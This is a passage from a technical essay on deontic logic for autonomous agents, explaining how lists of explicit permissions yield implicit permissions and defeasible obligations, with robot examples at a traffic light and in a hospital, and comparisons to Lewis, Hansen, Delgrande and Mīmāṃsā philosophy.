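Lewis (1981), in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, describes the same effect in a different setting. He was comparing ways to evaluate sentences like "if I looked in my pocket for a penny, I would find one". One method, due to Angelika Kratzer, treats facts about the actual world as premises and keeps as many of them as the "if" clause allows. Lewis showed that this amounts to ranking worlds by which premises they satisfy, using set inclusion. When several items are lumped into one premise, a world that lacks one of them gets no credit for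 the others. When they are divided, it does. (Lewis's premises are all true in the actual world, so that world is at the top of its own ranking. A permission base has no such requirement, since the robot may be in a situation that satisfies few of the entries or none.)

Different lists can also produce the same permissions. For example, {p ∧ q, p ∨ q} ranks s1 above s2 and s3, and both of those above s4, just as {p, q} does. The only difference is that s2 and s3 tie instead of being incomparable. The same situations are best under every condition, so P and O are the same.

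The example with p ∧ q also shows that when no situation in the context satisfies anything on the list, all of them tie, and everything possible is permitted in that model. This would be absurd for an agent that needs permission to act. Ciabattoni and colleagues therefore require a permission to hold in *every* model in which the designer's premises are true. These include models with further entries on the list, since △α only requires α to be on it.

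### Why the ranking is always smooth

We can prove smoothness here because the list is finite, whereas in Åqvist's framework it required an assumption about the ranking. Suppose the list has k entries, and let s be a situation in which ψ holds.

1. If s is not among the best ψ-situations, some ψ-situation t is strictly better.
2. t satisfies every entry that s satisfies, and at least one more.
3. If t is not among the best either, move to a better ψ-situation, and so on. Each move adds at least one entry. There are only k entries, so the process stops after at most k moves.
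4. The last situation is one of the best ψ-situations. It satisfies everything that s satisfies and more, so it is strictly better than s.

Every ψ-situation is therefore either among the best or worse than one of the best, which is the definition of smoothness. Cautious monotony follows by the proof given earlier, without any further axiom. The argument works even if the context is infinite, because it relies only on counting entries on the list.

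In the charity example, a larger gift is always better, so no gift is best. A finite list of explicit permissions can't express this ranking. A designer could list "give at least 100 euros", "give at least 1,000 euros" and so on, but the list has to end. If the last entry is "give at least a million euros", then giving one million and giving two million satisfy the same entries and tie for best, even if the designer thinks two million is better. With an infinite list, there could again be no best gift, and nothing would be permitted.

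### The conservativity theorem

Every permission base gives a transitive and smooth ranking. Any other special features of these rankings add no new laws about implicit permissions (P) and plain obligations (O) by themselves. This follows from the *conservativity theorem* of Ciabattoni and colleagues: assuming absoluteness, a formula without △ is valid in their logic exactly when it is provable in F+(CM). The new laws that △ adds all concern explicit permissions.

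There are two precedents. Lewis proved that every ordering of the kind he considers comes from some set of premises. *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (Lorini 2019) proves that models built from belief bases validate the same formulas about implicit belief as standard models do.

The main task is to find, for any finite preference model, a permission base that produces its ranking. Ciabattoni and colleagues add a fresh atomic sentence for each pair of worlds (v, u). They need pairs because, without absoluteness, each world v may have its own ranking. The atom for (v, u) is true in a world w if w is at least as good as u in v's ranking. The list of permissions at v consists of the atoms for all pairs whose first member is v.

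The paper's proof has a small gap. If all worlds have the same ranking, the construction reproduces that ranking everywhere, but the lists at different worlds still contain different atoms, and absoluteness requires a single shared list. The following simple repair, which is not in the paper, needs only one fresh atom per world.

For each world u, we add an atom x_u that is true in exactly the worlds that are at least as good as u. We put all these atoms on one list and use that list everywhere.

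- Suppose s ⪰ t. Whenever t is at least as good as some u, so is s, by transitivity. So every entry that t satisfies is also true in s.
- Suppose s ⪰ t does not hold. Every world is at least as good as itself, so x_t is true in t. But x_t is false in s, so t satisfies an entry that s doesn't.

Set inclusion therefore gives back exactly the original ranking.

In the earlier example, the hospital robot could use the lift with one tray (a), the ramp with one tray (b), or the lift with both trays (c). World b was better than c, and a was incomparable with both. On the list {x_a, x_b, x_c}, a satisfies {x_a}, b satisfies {x_b, x_c}, and c satisfies {x_c}. The list gives the required ranking because c's set is contained in b's and there are no other inclusions between the sets of different worlds.

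Parent and Benzmüller state the known result that F+(CM) proves exactly the formulas that are true in all smooth models. Models built from permission bases are smooth, so everything F+(CM) proves is true in them. Conversely, if F+(CM) does not prove a formula, then some finite preference model makes it false, by a 1994 result of Friedman and Halpern. One can rebuild this model from a list, and the formula stays false because it contains none of the new atoms.

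The theorem covers single formulas, and therefore any finite set of premises, but it does not extend to infinite sets. Infinitely many premises can describe an endless series of ever worse situations, which F+(CM) allows, but a list with k entries never gives more than k + 1 levels in a row.

### Artificial entries and realistic lists

No designer would write an entry like "the robot does at least as well as in situation c". Even when translated into more natural language, the fresh atoms in the hospital example look more like performance targets than permissions. x_a could be read as "takes the safest option", x_b as "takes the fastest option", and x_c as "is faster than with one tray in the lift".

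A more likely list is "use the lift", "use the ramp" and "carry one tray at a time". Then a satisfies the first and third entries, b the second and third, and c only the first. This makes c worse than a and incomparable with b. Under this ranking, a robot that has taken the lift must still carry one tray at a time, whereas under the old one it could carry both together.

Rational monotony can fail even for ordinary permissions, such as the three given to the robot in the lobby. The robot could wait, take the lift and ring, or take the lift without ringing. The first two options are best. In both, the robot rings if it takes the lift, so this conditional is obligatory. Not ringing is also permitted, because the robot may wait. But given that it does not ring, waiting and taking the lift without ringing are both best, since they are incomparable, and it is no longer obligatory that the robot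 rings if it takes the lift.

The fresh atoms are unusual only in how they relate to each other. Each is a plain atomic sentence, so even designers who list only atomic permissions can't count on any general law beyond F+(CM). The ranking comes mostly from the context, which contains only a few of the possible combinations of these atoms. For a real robot, the facts of its environment determine which combinations are possible, and the resulting ranking may not be the one the designer had in mind.

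The construction also adds new vocabulary whenever it needs to separate two worlds, which a designer's list can't do. If two situations agree on every atomic sentence that appears in the list, they satisfy the same entries and tie. For example, a list with no entry about noise can't rank quiet delivery above noisy delivery, even if the preference seems obvious to the designer. Lewis declined to say whether the premises people naturally choose also lump and divide items in the right way. The conservativity theorem leaves the same question open for permissions, since it guarantees that a suitable list exists but not that a designer would think to write it.

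## How implicit permissions are derived

The definition of the ranking implies that an entry that is true in one situation is also true in every situation at least as good. Ciabattoni and colleagues use this to derive implicit permissions from explicit ones.

### From explicit to implicit permission

Their Theorem 2 covers unconditional and conditional entries. Here α and β are formulas that a designer can list, and φ is any condition.

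- If △α and ♢(φ ∧ α) are true, then P(α/φ) is true.
- If △(β → α) and ♢(β ∧ α) are true, then P(α/β) is true.

Whatever is on the list is implicitly permitted under every condition it can be combined with. If the list contains "if β, then α", then α is implicitly permitted given β, provided β and α can be true together.

The proof for an unconditional entry has four steps:

1. By ♢(φ ∧ α), there is a situation s in the context where φ and α both hold.
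2. The ranking is smooth, so s is either one of the best φ-situations or worse than one of them. Either way, there is a best φ-situation t that is at least as good as s.
3. Since α is on the list and true in s, it is true in t.
4. So α is true in one of the best φ-situations, which is what P(α/φ) means.

For a conditional entry, we treat β → α as the listed formula and β as the condition. Since β and α can be true together, so can β and β → α. By the four steps, β → α is true in one of the best β-situations. Since β is also true there, so is α.

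The possibility statements are necessary. If "fly" is on the list but the robot doesn't fly in any situation in the context, then it doesn't fly in any of the best situations, so P(fly/⊤) is false.

The same proof works for several entries together. If α and β are both on the list, and φ, α and β can all be true together, then doing both α and β is permitted given φ. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used a similar rule for obligations, which he called Consistent Aggregation. As van der Torre and Tan explain it, two obligations combine into an obligation to do both only if they are consistent.

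For permissions, this rule can allow an agent to do more than its designer intended. Suppose a laboratory robot is permitted to open the inner door of an airlock and is also permitted to open the outer door. If it is physically possible to open both at once, the robot is permitted to do so. A designer who wants only one door open at a time has to list "inner door open and outer door closed" and "outer door open and inner door closed" as the permissions instead.

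### What does not follow

An implicit permission need not hold under every condition it is compatible with. Suppose the list contains only "the robot is quiet", and the context has three situations:

- s1: the floor is carpeted, and the robot drives fast and is quiet.
- s2: the floor is tiled, and the robot drives slowly and is quiet.
- s3: the floor is tiled, and the robot drives fast and is noisy.

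The best situations are s1 and s2. The robot drives fast in s1, so driving fast is implicitly permitted even though it isn't on the list. Given a tiled floor, only s2 is best, so driving fast is no longer permitted, although it is still possible, as in s3. If the designer had also listed "drive fast", s3 would satisfy an entry that s2 does not, and the robot would be permitted to drive fast on tiles too. Ciabattoni and colleagues make the same point with an abstract model and conclude that explicit permissions are stronger than implicit ones. A designer should therefore list an act without a condition only if it is acceptable under every condition.

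Conditional entries are more limited. From △(β → α) we get permission for α given β, but not given every φ that is compatible with both. Suppose a robot's list contains "if the light is green, cross" and "charge", and there are two situations, both in the rain. In the first, the light is green and the robot crosses without charging. In the second, the light is red and the robot is charging at the kerb. The second situation satisfies the charging entry, and it also satisfies the crossing entry because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The second situation is therefore the only best one, and P(cross/rain) is false.

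But crossing is permitted given rain *and* a green light. This follows from applying the theorem to the entry "if the light is green, cross" with "rain and green" as the condition. In general, one can add facts to the condition of a listed permission as long as the combination remains possible.

### The robot at the intersection

Ciabattoni and colleagues apply the theorem to the robot at the traffic light. In symbols, its two listed permissions are as follows, where "vehicle" always means a vehicle approaching from the right:

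- The green entry: green → cross.
- The clear-road entry: ((green or orange) and no vehicle) → cross.

Two further premises are that the light is always exactly one of red, green and flashing orange, and that it is possible for the robot to cross when the light is neither red nor orange and no vehicle is coming.

Premises *entail* a conclusion if the conclusion is true throughout every model in which the premises are true throughout. The paper reports four results:

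| Condition | Do the premises entail permission to cross? |
|---|---|
| red | no |
| green | yes |
| flashing orange | no |
| not red and no vehicle | yes |

The result for green follows directly from Theorem 2. A light that is neither red nor orange is green, so crossing on green is possible according to the premises.

The derivation for "not red and no vehicle" starts from the same possible crossing. That crossing satisfies both entries, so one of the best situations under this condition does too. In that situation the light is green or orange and no vehicle is coming, so the clear-road entry implies that the robot crosses.

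A single model proves both negative results by serving as a counterexample for each. Its only situation has a green light, no vehicle, and the robot crossing. All the premises are true in this model, but it has no situation with a red or orange light, so nothing is permitted under those conditions.

This counterexample may look like a technicality. Crossing on red is certainly possible, and a designer could add that as a premise. So consider a model in which all combinations are possible and the list contains exactly the two entries. With three colours, a vehicle or none, and crossing or waiting, there are 12 situations. ("Waiting" here just means not crossing.)

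| Light | Vehicle | Robot | Green entry | Clear-road entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | no | crosses | true | true |
| green | no | waits | false | false |
| green | yes | crosses | true | true |
| green | yes | waits | false | true |
| orange | no | crosses | true | true |
| orange | no | waits | true | false |
| orange | yes | crosses | true | true |
| orange | yes | waits | true | true |
| red | no | crosses | true | true |
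| red | no | waits | true | true |
| red | yes | crosses | true | true |
| red | yes | waits | true | true |

Neither entry applies at a red light, so all four red situations satisfy both entries vacuously and tie for best. P(cross/red) is therefore true in this model. If the robot looked up its permissions in this table, it would drive through red lights, whether or not a vehicle was coming.

### Why the agent must test entailment

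P(cross/red) is true in the table only because the list has no entry about red lights. If we add the entry "if the light is red, wait", waiting at a red light becomes better than crossing, so P(cross/red) becomes false. The original premises are still true in the new model, since they allow further entries on the list. So the premises do not entail permission to cross on red, even when all 12 combinations are stated to be possible.

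The premises don't entail permission to wait on red either, because we could instead add "if the light is red, cross", which makes P(wait/red) false.

The designer cannot use a finite set of premises to guarantee that the list is complete. A premise can state that a particular formula is not on the list, but there is always some tautology that the premises don't mention, and adding it to the list would change neither the ranking nor the truth of any premise.

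An agent that needs permission to act should therefore act only on permissions that its premises entail, because these hold whatever else is on the list. A permission that is true in some model but not entailed may be only tacit, and the next entry on the list could remove it.

The agent also has to check permission under the right condition. Under the paper's premises, crossing is permitted given "not red and no vehicle", but this permission comes from the possibility of crossing on green. The premises do not entail permission to cross given "orange and no vehicle", although the clear-road entry was written for this case, because they leave open whether the robot can cross on orange at all. A barrier might come down whenever the light flashes, for example. If the designer adds that crossing on orange with no vehicle is possible, the permission follows by Theorem 2. The robot should therefore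 include everything relevant that it knows in the condition, and the designer should state which combinations are possible.

The robot's observations should go into the condition, not the premises. If the robot sees a red light and adds "the light is red" as a premise, the light has to be red in every situation in the context, which contradicts the premise that crossing on green is possible. Contradictory premises have no models, so they entail everything, including permission to cross on red. To treat the red light as settled, the robot would first have to delete any possibility statements that conflict with it.

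### A shortcut for finding entailed permissions

Checking every model is impossible, since there are infinitely many possible lists. For simple lists there is a shorter test, which does not appear in the paper. It requires three things:

- The list B consists of propositional formulas, so its entries do not contain △. The condition ψ and the act φ are propositional as well.
- K is a propositional formula that states the known facts, such as "the light has exactly one colour".
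- The premises state that every combination of truth values that K allows is possible. (It is enough to consider the atomic sentences in B, K, φ and ψ.)

A subset of the list is *maximal* if it is consistent with ψ and K, but adding any other entry from the list would make it inconsistent with them. The premises entail P(φ/ψ) exactly when φ follows from some maximal subset together with ψ and K.

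First, suppose that φ follows from some maximal subset M together with ψ and K.

1. M, ψ and K are consistent, so K allows a combination that makes them all true. The premises state that this combination is possible, so every model of the premises has a situation s in which M, ψ and K are true.
2. By smoothness, some best ψ-situation t is at least as good as s.
3. The entries in M are on the list and true in s, so they are also true in t, whatever other entries the list contains.
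4. M, ψ and K are therefore all true in t, and so is φ. Hence P(φ/ψ) is true in every model of the premises.

For the other direction, suppose that φ does not follow from any maximal subset together with ψ and K. We need a model in which the premises are true but P(φ/ψ) is false. We take all the combinations that K allows as the context and add ¬φ to the list if it isn't already there.

1. Let s be any situation in which ψ and φ are true, and let N be the set of entries from the original list B that are true in s.
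2. N is consistent with ψ and K, so it is contained in some maximal subset M.
3. φ does not follow from M, ψ and K, so there is a situation t in which M and ψ are true and φ is false.
4. t satisfies everything in N and also ¬φ, which s does not satisfy. So t is strictly better than s, and s is not one of the best ψ-situations.
5. Since s could be any ψ-situation with φ, none of the best ψ-situations has φ, and P(φ/ψ) is false.

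To show that φ is permitted, one only needs to find a set of entries that is consistent with the condition and the facts and that, together with them, implies φ. Any such set can be extended to a maximal subset that still implies φ, so in practice one doesn't need to find the maximal subset itself. The smaller set also explains the permission, since the designer can see from it which entries the robot relied on.

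For the robot, with all 12 combinations stated to be possible, the test gives these results:

| Condition | Permission to cross | Permission to wait |
|---|---|---|
| green | yes | no |
| orange, no vehicle | yes | no |
| orange, vehicle | no | no |
| orange, vehicle unknown | no | no |
| red | no | no |

Both entries are consistent with each of these conditions, so the only maximal subset is the whole list. At a green light, the list implies that the robot crosses, but at a red light it implies nothing about crossing.

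The answer also depends on how the act is described. The premises entail permission to cross on green, but not permission to cross fast or to cross slowly, because neither entry mentions speed. Every actual crossing has some speed, so a robot that needs permission for every detail of what it does can never cross, while one that needs only permission to cross may do so at any speed. The logic doesn't determine how detailed the description must be, so the designer has to decide which details matter and write them into the entries.

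### Other uses of maximal consistent subsets

Reasoning from maximal consistent subsets is an established way to deal with conflicting norms. Jörg Hansen's *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives* (2007) starts from a list of commands instead of permissions. In one of its definitions, A is obligatory given C if A follows from C together with *every* maximal subset of the commands that is consistent with C. If one command requires A, another requires B, and C rules out doing both, then neither A nor B is obligatory, but "A or B" is.

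Hansen also mentions a "credulous ought", which requires only that A follow from *some* maximal subset. This has the same form as the shortcut for permissions, but with commands it produces conflicting obligations, since the agent ought to do A and ought to do B but cannot do both. Permissions only give the agent a choice, so a robot that may charge and may deliver, but can't do both, can pick one.

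In *A Preference-Based Approach to Defeasible Deontic Inference*, Delgrande (2020) ranks situations by which conditional obligations they violate. He proves that, once the rules are adjusted for exceptions, the best situations given some facts are exactly those that satisfy a maximal set of rules consistent with these facts. But he adopts permissive closure, so an act is permissible if it is *consistent* with the facts and some maximal set of rules, whereas the shortcut requires the act to *follow* from them.

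For example, when the light is red, crossing is consistent with the robot's two entries but doesn't follow from them. In Delgrande's system, a permission can only cancel an obligation, so if the two entries were permissions and the robot had no other norms, they would have no effect and the robot would be free to do anything.

Hansen warns against writing conditional commands as ordinary "if … then" statements, because one can then reason backwards from them. In his example, someone must wear a raincoat if it rains and his best suit if it doesn't. If the suit is at the laundry, it follows that he must wear a raincoat, even in dry weather.

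A permission base has a version of the same problem. Suppose a hospital robot may cross the yard if it is dry, and may cut through a ward if it is raining. The yard gate is locked, and the robot has no information about the weather. Both entries are consistent with the robot not crossing the yard, and together with that condition they imply that it is raining and that the robot cuts through the ward. The entries therefore entail permission to cut through the ward given that the robot does not cross the yard, although the designer intended this permission only for rain.

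If the robot learns that the weather is dry, it loses the permission. The permission given only the locked gate is still entailed, but the robot now has to check a more specific condition, a locked gate in dry weather. A cautious robot can avoid this problem by testing the permission separately for each possible state of the relevant facts that it can't see or control, and acting only if every test succeeds. Here the test fails for dry weather, so the robot stays out of the ward until it knows that it is raining. At the intersection, the same precaution still lets the robot cross on green without knowing whether a vehicle is coming.

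### Writing exceptions into the condition

That last result may worry the designer, because it permits the robot to cross on green even when a vehicle is coming from the right. The green entry has no exception for vehicles. The clear-road entry mentions vehicles, but it adds another permission without restricting the green entry.

Adding another entry can't fix this, because extra premises only rule out models and so never remove an entailed permission. If the designer adds "if the light is green and a vehicle is coming, wait", the robot gets permission to wait but keeps its permission to cross.

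A medical example from Delgrande shows how dangerous this could be. A first-aid agent should give water to an overheated person, but not to one whose consciousness is impaired, because they might inhale it. Delgrande's system makes the more specific rule override the general one by rewriting the general rule to apply only when the exception does not. The general rule here becomes "if the person is overheated and fully conscious, give water". If a designer put the two original rules in a permission base, an agent treating an overheated, barely conscious person would have permission to give water and permission not to.

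With a permission base, the designer has to do this rewriting by hand and delete the old entry. In the intersection example, deleting the green entry is enough, because the clear-road entry already covers green lights with no vehicle coming. A green light alone then no longer gives the robot permission to cross. The robot must also know that no vehicle is coming, so each exception also adds something for it to check.

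Sometimes several entries need editing. Suppose the designer of the original list wants to withdraw permission to cross whenever an ambulance siren is sounding. Either of the two entries alone permits crossing on green when no vehicle is coming, so the designer has to add "no siren" to both conditions. The designer can then check that nothing was missed by running the shortcut again with a siren in the condition. Ciabattoni and colleagues plan to add formal operations for retracting and revising permissions, but their current logic has none.

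### Permission to wait

When the light is red, or flashing orange with a vehicle coming, the robot has no permission to cross and no permission to wait, although it has to do one or the other.

If we list only "if the light is red, wait", the robot still has no permission when the light is orange and a vehicle is coming. The unconditional entry "wait" covers both cases. By Theorem 2, the robot may then wait under every condition under which waiting is possible. It keeps its permissions to cross and gets no permission to cross on red. At a green light it may now either wait or cross, which also affects whether it is obliged to cross.

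If "wait" includes stopping in the middle of the intersection, the unconditional entry permits that too. The designer can prevent this by listing "if the robot is not yet on the road, wait" and "if the robot is already on the road, keep crossing" instead. Before deployment, the designer can use the shortcut to check that the robot has permission for at least one available option in every combination of light, traffic and position.

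## How defeasible prohibitions and obligations are derived

A designer who lists only a robot's permissions will still want to know what the robot must and must not do. Ciabattoni and colleagues derive these obligations and prohibitions by checking, for each act, whether the premises entail permission to do it and whether they entail permission not to do it.

- φ is *defeasibly prohibited* given ψ, written F*(φ/ψ), if the premises entail P(¬φ/ψ) and do not entail P(φ/ψ).
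- φ is *defeasibly obligatory* given ψ, written O*(φ/ψ), if ¬φ is defeasibly prohibited given ψ. In other words, the premises entail permission for φ and do not entail permission for ¬φ.
- φ is *tacitly permitted* given ψ if it is not defeasibly prohibited given ψ.

P and O are true or false in a single model, whereas F* and O* depend on all the models of the premises. F* and O* describe what a set of premises supports, so a designer can't write them into an entry or use them as premises.

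There are four possible cases:

| The premises entail permission for | Status of φ | Status of ¬φ | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ only | obligatory | prohibited | φ |
| ¬φ only | prohibited | obligatory | ¬φ |
| both | neither | neither | either one |
| neither | neither | neither | it has no permission for either |

The last two rows have the same obligations and prohibitions, and in both, φ and ¬φ are tacitly permitted. But the agent has a free choice in the third row and no permission to act on in the fourth. The formal notion of tacit permission is broader than the everyday one because it also covers every act for which the premises entail permission.

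### Why a prohibition needs two clauses

Ciabattoni and colleagues reject the simpler definition of prohibition as the absence of permission, because it can prohibit both an action and its negation. Suppose the list contains only α, and the premises state that α and β are both possible. The premises entail neither permission for β nor permission for ¬β, so both would be prohibited. For example, a robot whose list mentions only charging would break a norm whether it hummed or kept quiet.

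Von Wright avoided this contradiction by always permitting the agent to refrain. F* instead prohibits either doing an act or refraining from it only if the premises permit the other, so the agent always has a permitted way to comply.

The other clause is needed for free choices. If permission for ¬φ were enough to prohibit φ, a robot with permission to charge and permission not to charge would be prohibited from doing either.

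A stronger requirement would be that the premises entail that φ is *not* permitted. This would be a plain prohibition, which a list of permissions almost never supports. The following argument for this is not in the paper. Suppose the premises consist of propositional entries, possibility statements and facts, and that φ and ψ are also propositional.

1. If the premises allow φ and ψ to be true together, they have a model with a situation in which both hold.
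2. Add φ to the list in that model. The premises are still true, since they allow further entries.
3. By Theorem 2, which derives implicit permissions from listed entries, φ is now permitted given ψ.
4. So the premises do not entail that φ is not permitted given ψ.

Such premises therefore support plain prohibitions only of acts that the facts already rule out. A prohibition that the robot could violate must be derived from what is missing from the list, and it can lapse if the designer adds the missing item.

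### An obligation that lapses

Ciabattoni and colleagues illustrate this with the shortest possible list. It contains only p, and the only other premise is that p is possible.

By Theorem 2, △p and ♢p entail permission for p. They do not entail permission for ¬p, because they have a model with a single situation, in which p is true. So p is defeasibly obligatory. If the designer adds △¬p and ♢¬p, the premises also entail permission for ¬p, so p is no longer obligatory.

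Neither new premise is enough alone. With only ♢¬p, the list might still contain only p, which makes every situation with p better than every situation without it. With only △¬p, p might be true in every situation. A new fact can therefore also end an obligation. For example, if the robot may leave the room but the door might be locked from outside, it ought to stay until it learns that it can leave.

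Adding premises never removes an entailed permission, so an obligation to do a given act under a given condition can appear at most once and lapse at most once. After it lapses, the designer can restore it only by deleting premises.

### Obligations at the intersection

This example uses the robot's two original entries again, with premises stating that all 12 combinations of light, traffic and action are possible. The table shows the result of applying the definitions to the permissions found with the shortcut, first for the original list and then for the list with the unconditional entry "wait" added.

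| Condition | Original list | With "wait" added |
|---|---|---|
| green | must cross | may cross or wait |
| green, vehicle | must cross | may cross or wait |
| orange, no vehicle | must cross | may cross or wait |
| orange, vehicle | no permission for either | must wait |
| orange, vehicle unknown | no permission for either | must wait |
| red | no permission for either | must wait |

The new entry ends an obligation at green and creates one at red. At green, the robot already had permission to cross, so permission to wait gives it a choice. At red, it had no permission at all, so permission to wait makes waiting obligatory and crossing prohibited, even though the designer never wrote a prohibition on crossing.

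In the second row of the original list, the robot is defeasibly obliged to drive into the path of an oncoming vehicle, because the green entry has no exception for vehicles and the designer did not think to permit the robot to wait.

Here, leaving out the permission to *refrain* pushes the robot to act, even though one expects an oversight under prohibitive closure to make the agent too passive. A designer who wants oversights to be safe should therefore first permit whatever counts as holding still, and only then add permissions to act.

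### Should a permission count as a preference?

In the ranking, satisfying an entry can improve a situation's position but never worsen it. Ciabattoni and colleagues describe an explicit permission as something that preserves or improves a situation's normative status. Most people, however, would not take "you may cross" to mean that crossing is better than waiting.

This is why charging (p) and delivering (q) were both obligatory in the plain sense in the earlier model with the list {p, q}. But the premises do not entail these plain obligations, because the list might also contain "don't charge" and "don't deliver". The premises support only the defeasible obligations O*(p/⊤) and O*(q/⊤), which lapse once the designer adds those two entries.

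The Mīmāṃsā school of Sanskrit philosophy held almost the opposite view. Its philosophers studied the commands in the Vedas, the sacred texts of Hinduism, as one consistent body of norms. In *Mīmāṃsā on ‘better-not’ Permissions*, Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi (2025) reconstruct the school's account of permission and formalize it. On this account, every permission is an exception to a prohibition or to an obligation to refrain, and it always concerns something one had better not do.

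One of their examples comes from Kumārila, who wrote in the seventh century. Eating at the house of someone who is performing a certain sacrifice is forbidden, but it is permitted once the host has bought Soma, a plant used as an offering. A guest who then eats incurs no sanction, while one who still declines earns a reward.

In the formal logic, permission for φ given ψ implies a preference for ¬φ given ψ. The preference compares only situations that agree on everything except φ and whatever is equivalent to it. Two conditions must hold:

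- Starting from a situation with ψ and ¬φ, no better situation of this kind has ψ and φ.
- At least one situation with ψ and φ has a better counterpart with ψ and ¬φ.

If the comparison were not restricted to otherwise identical situations, the logic would rank someone who declines wine but commits a serious crime above someone who drinks wine and harms nobody.

The two logics disagree about more than the direction of the preference:

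| | Permission-base logic | Mīmāṃsā logic |
|---|---|---|
| Can φ and ¬φ both be permitted under the same condition? | yes, this gives a free choice | no |
| Can an act be both permitted and obligatory? | yes, every defeasibly obligatory act is permitted | no, the permission would add nothing new |
| Are there unconditional permissions? | yes | no, each needs a more general ban to make an exception to |
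| What about acts that no norm addresses? | the agent may not act on the silence | they are normatively indifferent, like most of everyday life |

A story that Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi take from the legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón shows why a permission might require a prior ban. The new chief of a hunting tribe permits hunting on certain days but doesn't forbid it on the others. The tribe is dissatisfied because nothing has changed. Under prohibitive closure, the tribe could not have hunted at all without the chief's permission, so it would have reason to celebrate. Each permission on a robot's list likewise lifts a default ban, so the Mīmāṃsā idea that permissions are exceptions fits such an agent quite well.

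The idea that permitted acts are undesirable fits less well, because a default ban covers everything the designer has not considered, most of which may be harmless. Crossing on green, for example, is permitted but not undesirable. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi themselves note that a right to vote does not make it better to stay at home, and they conclude that Mīmāṃsā permissions are not rights.

The Indian Philosophy Blog post *Further notes on Mīmāṃsā permission* (2024) mentions a colleague who doubted whether a "better-not permission" is a permission at all. The post replies that "permission" has many meanings in English, and that Mīmāṃsā authors reserve the standard Sanskrit words for one of them and use other terms for the rest. So the Mīmāṃsā account need not compete with a general theory of permission. The permission base still has a problem if some entries on a designer's list are concessions.

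The hospital robot from the previous section is permitted to cut through a ward if it is raining. Presumably its designer would rather keep robots out of wards and permits this only to keep the robot dry. But if that is the only entry about wards, and cutting through one in the rain is possible, the robot is defeasibly *obliged* to do so when it rains. The designer can end the obligation by adding the entry "if it is raining, stay out of the ward", provided that staying out is possible. The robot is then free to do either, but no entry marks staying out as better.

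No choice of entries can fully express the concession. Suppose that for every rainy situation in which the robot cuts through the ward, there is a better, otherwise identical one in which it stays out. Then cutting through is never among the best options, so it is not permitted. The Mīmāṃsā logic avoids this because it treats permission as a basic operator, which implies a preference but is not defined by the best situations.

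A good defence of O* is that it does not need the preference. The shortcut finds entailed permissions by looking for consistent sets of entries, without ranking situations as better or worse. O* then works by elimination. The robot must either cross or not cross, it needs permission for whichever it does, and it has permission only to cross, so crossing is required even if the designer has no preference for it.

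This argument is sound if refraining needs permission as much as acting does. That requirement is reasonable for a robot stopped in the middle of an intersection, but much less so for a robot at the kerb. Anyone who follows von Wright in always permitting the agent to refrain will reject the obligation. The word "obligatory" also suggests a reason to cross, but O* means only that the robot has no permission to do anything else. A designer can settle the matter case by case by listing "if the light is green, wait" alongside "if the light is green, cross" wherever both are acceptable.

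Mīmāṃsā authors would object to some of these obligations and prohibitions for another reason, because they require that one can both obey and violate a command. A Vedic text seems to forbid kindling fire in the sky, but they concluded that it can't be a prohibition because nobody could kindle one there. F* doesn't require this. If the premises state that the robot never flies, flying is defeasibly prohibited even if "fly" is on the list. The prohibition is harmless because the robot can't violate it, but it may confuse someone who reads the derived norms as instructions.

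### A stronger condition and a longer list

A defeasible obligation can cease to hold locally, under a stronger condition, or globally, when someone adds a premise. These two cases are easy to confuse.

The robot example illustrates both. Suppose the designer starts with the list that includes "wait" and adds "if the light is red and a police officer waves the robot on, cross". All combinations are again possible.

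- Before the addition, the robot had to wait at red even when an officer waved it on. Now it may wait or cross. The condition is the same, but the list is longer.
- On the new list, the robot must wait given only that the light is red, and may do either given that the light is red and an officer is waving. The list is the same, but the condition is stronger.

The robot must wait again when the officer stops waving. But as long as the new entry is on the list, no additional premise will oblige it to wait while an officer is waving. The entry also does not oblige the robot to obey the officer, because the unconditional permission to wait still applies. To require crossing, the designer has to remove that permission for cases where an officer is waving.

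Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, follows John Horty in arguing that entailment should be non-monotonic, so that new premises can withdraw an obligation. People who receive a general instruction apply it to more specific cases unless they learn of a reason not to. An obligation to wait at red would be of little use to a robot in the rain if it did not apply there. Yet in ordinary preference-based logics, O(wait/red) does not entail O(wait/red and rain). Letting any condition be added to "red" would allow no exception for the officer. Parent calls the search for a middle course the "strengthening problem", and approaches it by combining non-monotonic entailment with two rankings of situations, one by how ideal they are and one by how normal.

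O* is an intermediate approach that uses a single ranking. "Wait" is on the list without a condition, so by Theorem 2 waiting is permitted in red and rain if it is possible there. No entry permits crossing in red and rain, so waiting remains obligatory. The obligation carries over to more specific conditions by default and lapses only where the premises permit the alternative. However, it does not carry over if the premises don't settle whether the robot can wait in the rain.

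### Cautious monotony fails for O*

Cautious monotony lets an agent keep its other obligations after fulfilling one. It holds for plain obligations in every model built from a permission base, but the following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that it does not hold for O*.

Suppose a delivery robot has two entries on its list, where p means that it delivers a parcel and q means that it rings the bell:

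- p ∧ q: "deliver the parcel and ring the bell".
- p → ¬q: "if you deliver the parcel, don't ring the bell".

The designer wants to permit delivery with or without ringing. All four combinations of p and q are possible, and the premises say so.

1. Since p ∧ q is on the list and possible, the premises entail permission to deliver and permission to ring.
2. They don't entail permission not to deliver. Suppose the list also contains p. A situation without a delivery then satisfies only the second entry. Delivering without ringing satisfies that entry and p as well, so it is better.
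3. They don't entail permission not to ring either. Suppose the list also contains q instead of p. A situation without ringing then satisfies at most the second entry. Ringing without delivering satisfies that entry and q, so it is better.
4. By steps 1 to 3, O*(p/⊤) and O*(q/⊤) hold. The robot ought to deliver, and it ought to ring.
5. Given that the robot delivers, the first entry permits it to ring and the second permits it not to. So O*(q/p) fails.

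The robot loses its obligation to ring by fulfilling its obligation to deliver. Rational monotony fails in the same example, because delivering is also permitted.

The proof of cautious monotony for plain obligations works inside one model, but here no single model contains both obligations. Step 2 extends the designer's list so that delivering is obligatory, and step 3 extends it differently so that ringing is obligatory. If one extension made both obligatory in the plain sense, ringing would also be obligatory given delivery, which step 5 rules out.

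For the same reason, two obligations under O* do not imply an obligation to do both. The robot ought to deliver and ought to ring, but it has no obligation to do both. The second entry on the list is logically equivalent to "don't both deliver and ring", and since it is listed and possible, the robot has permission not to do both. With plain obligations, two obligations under the same condition always imply an obligation to do both.

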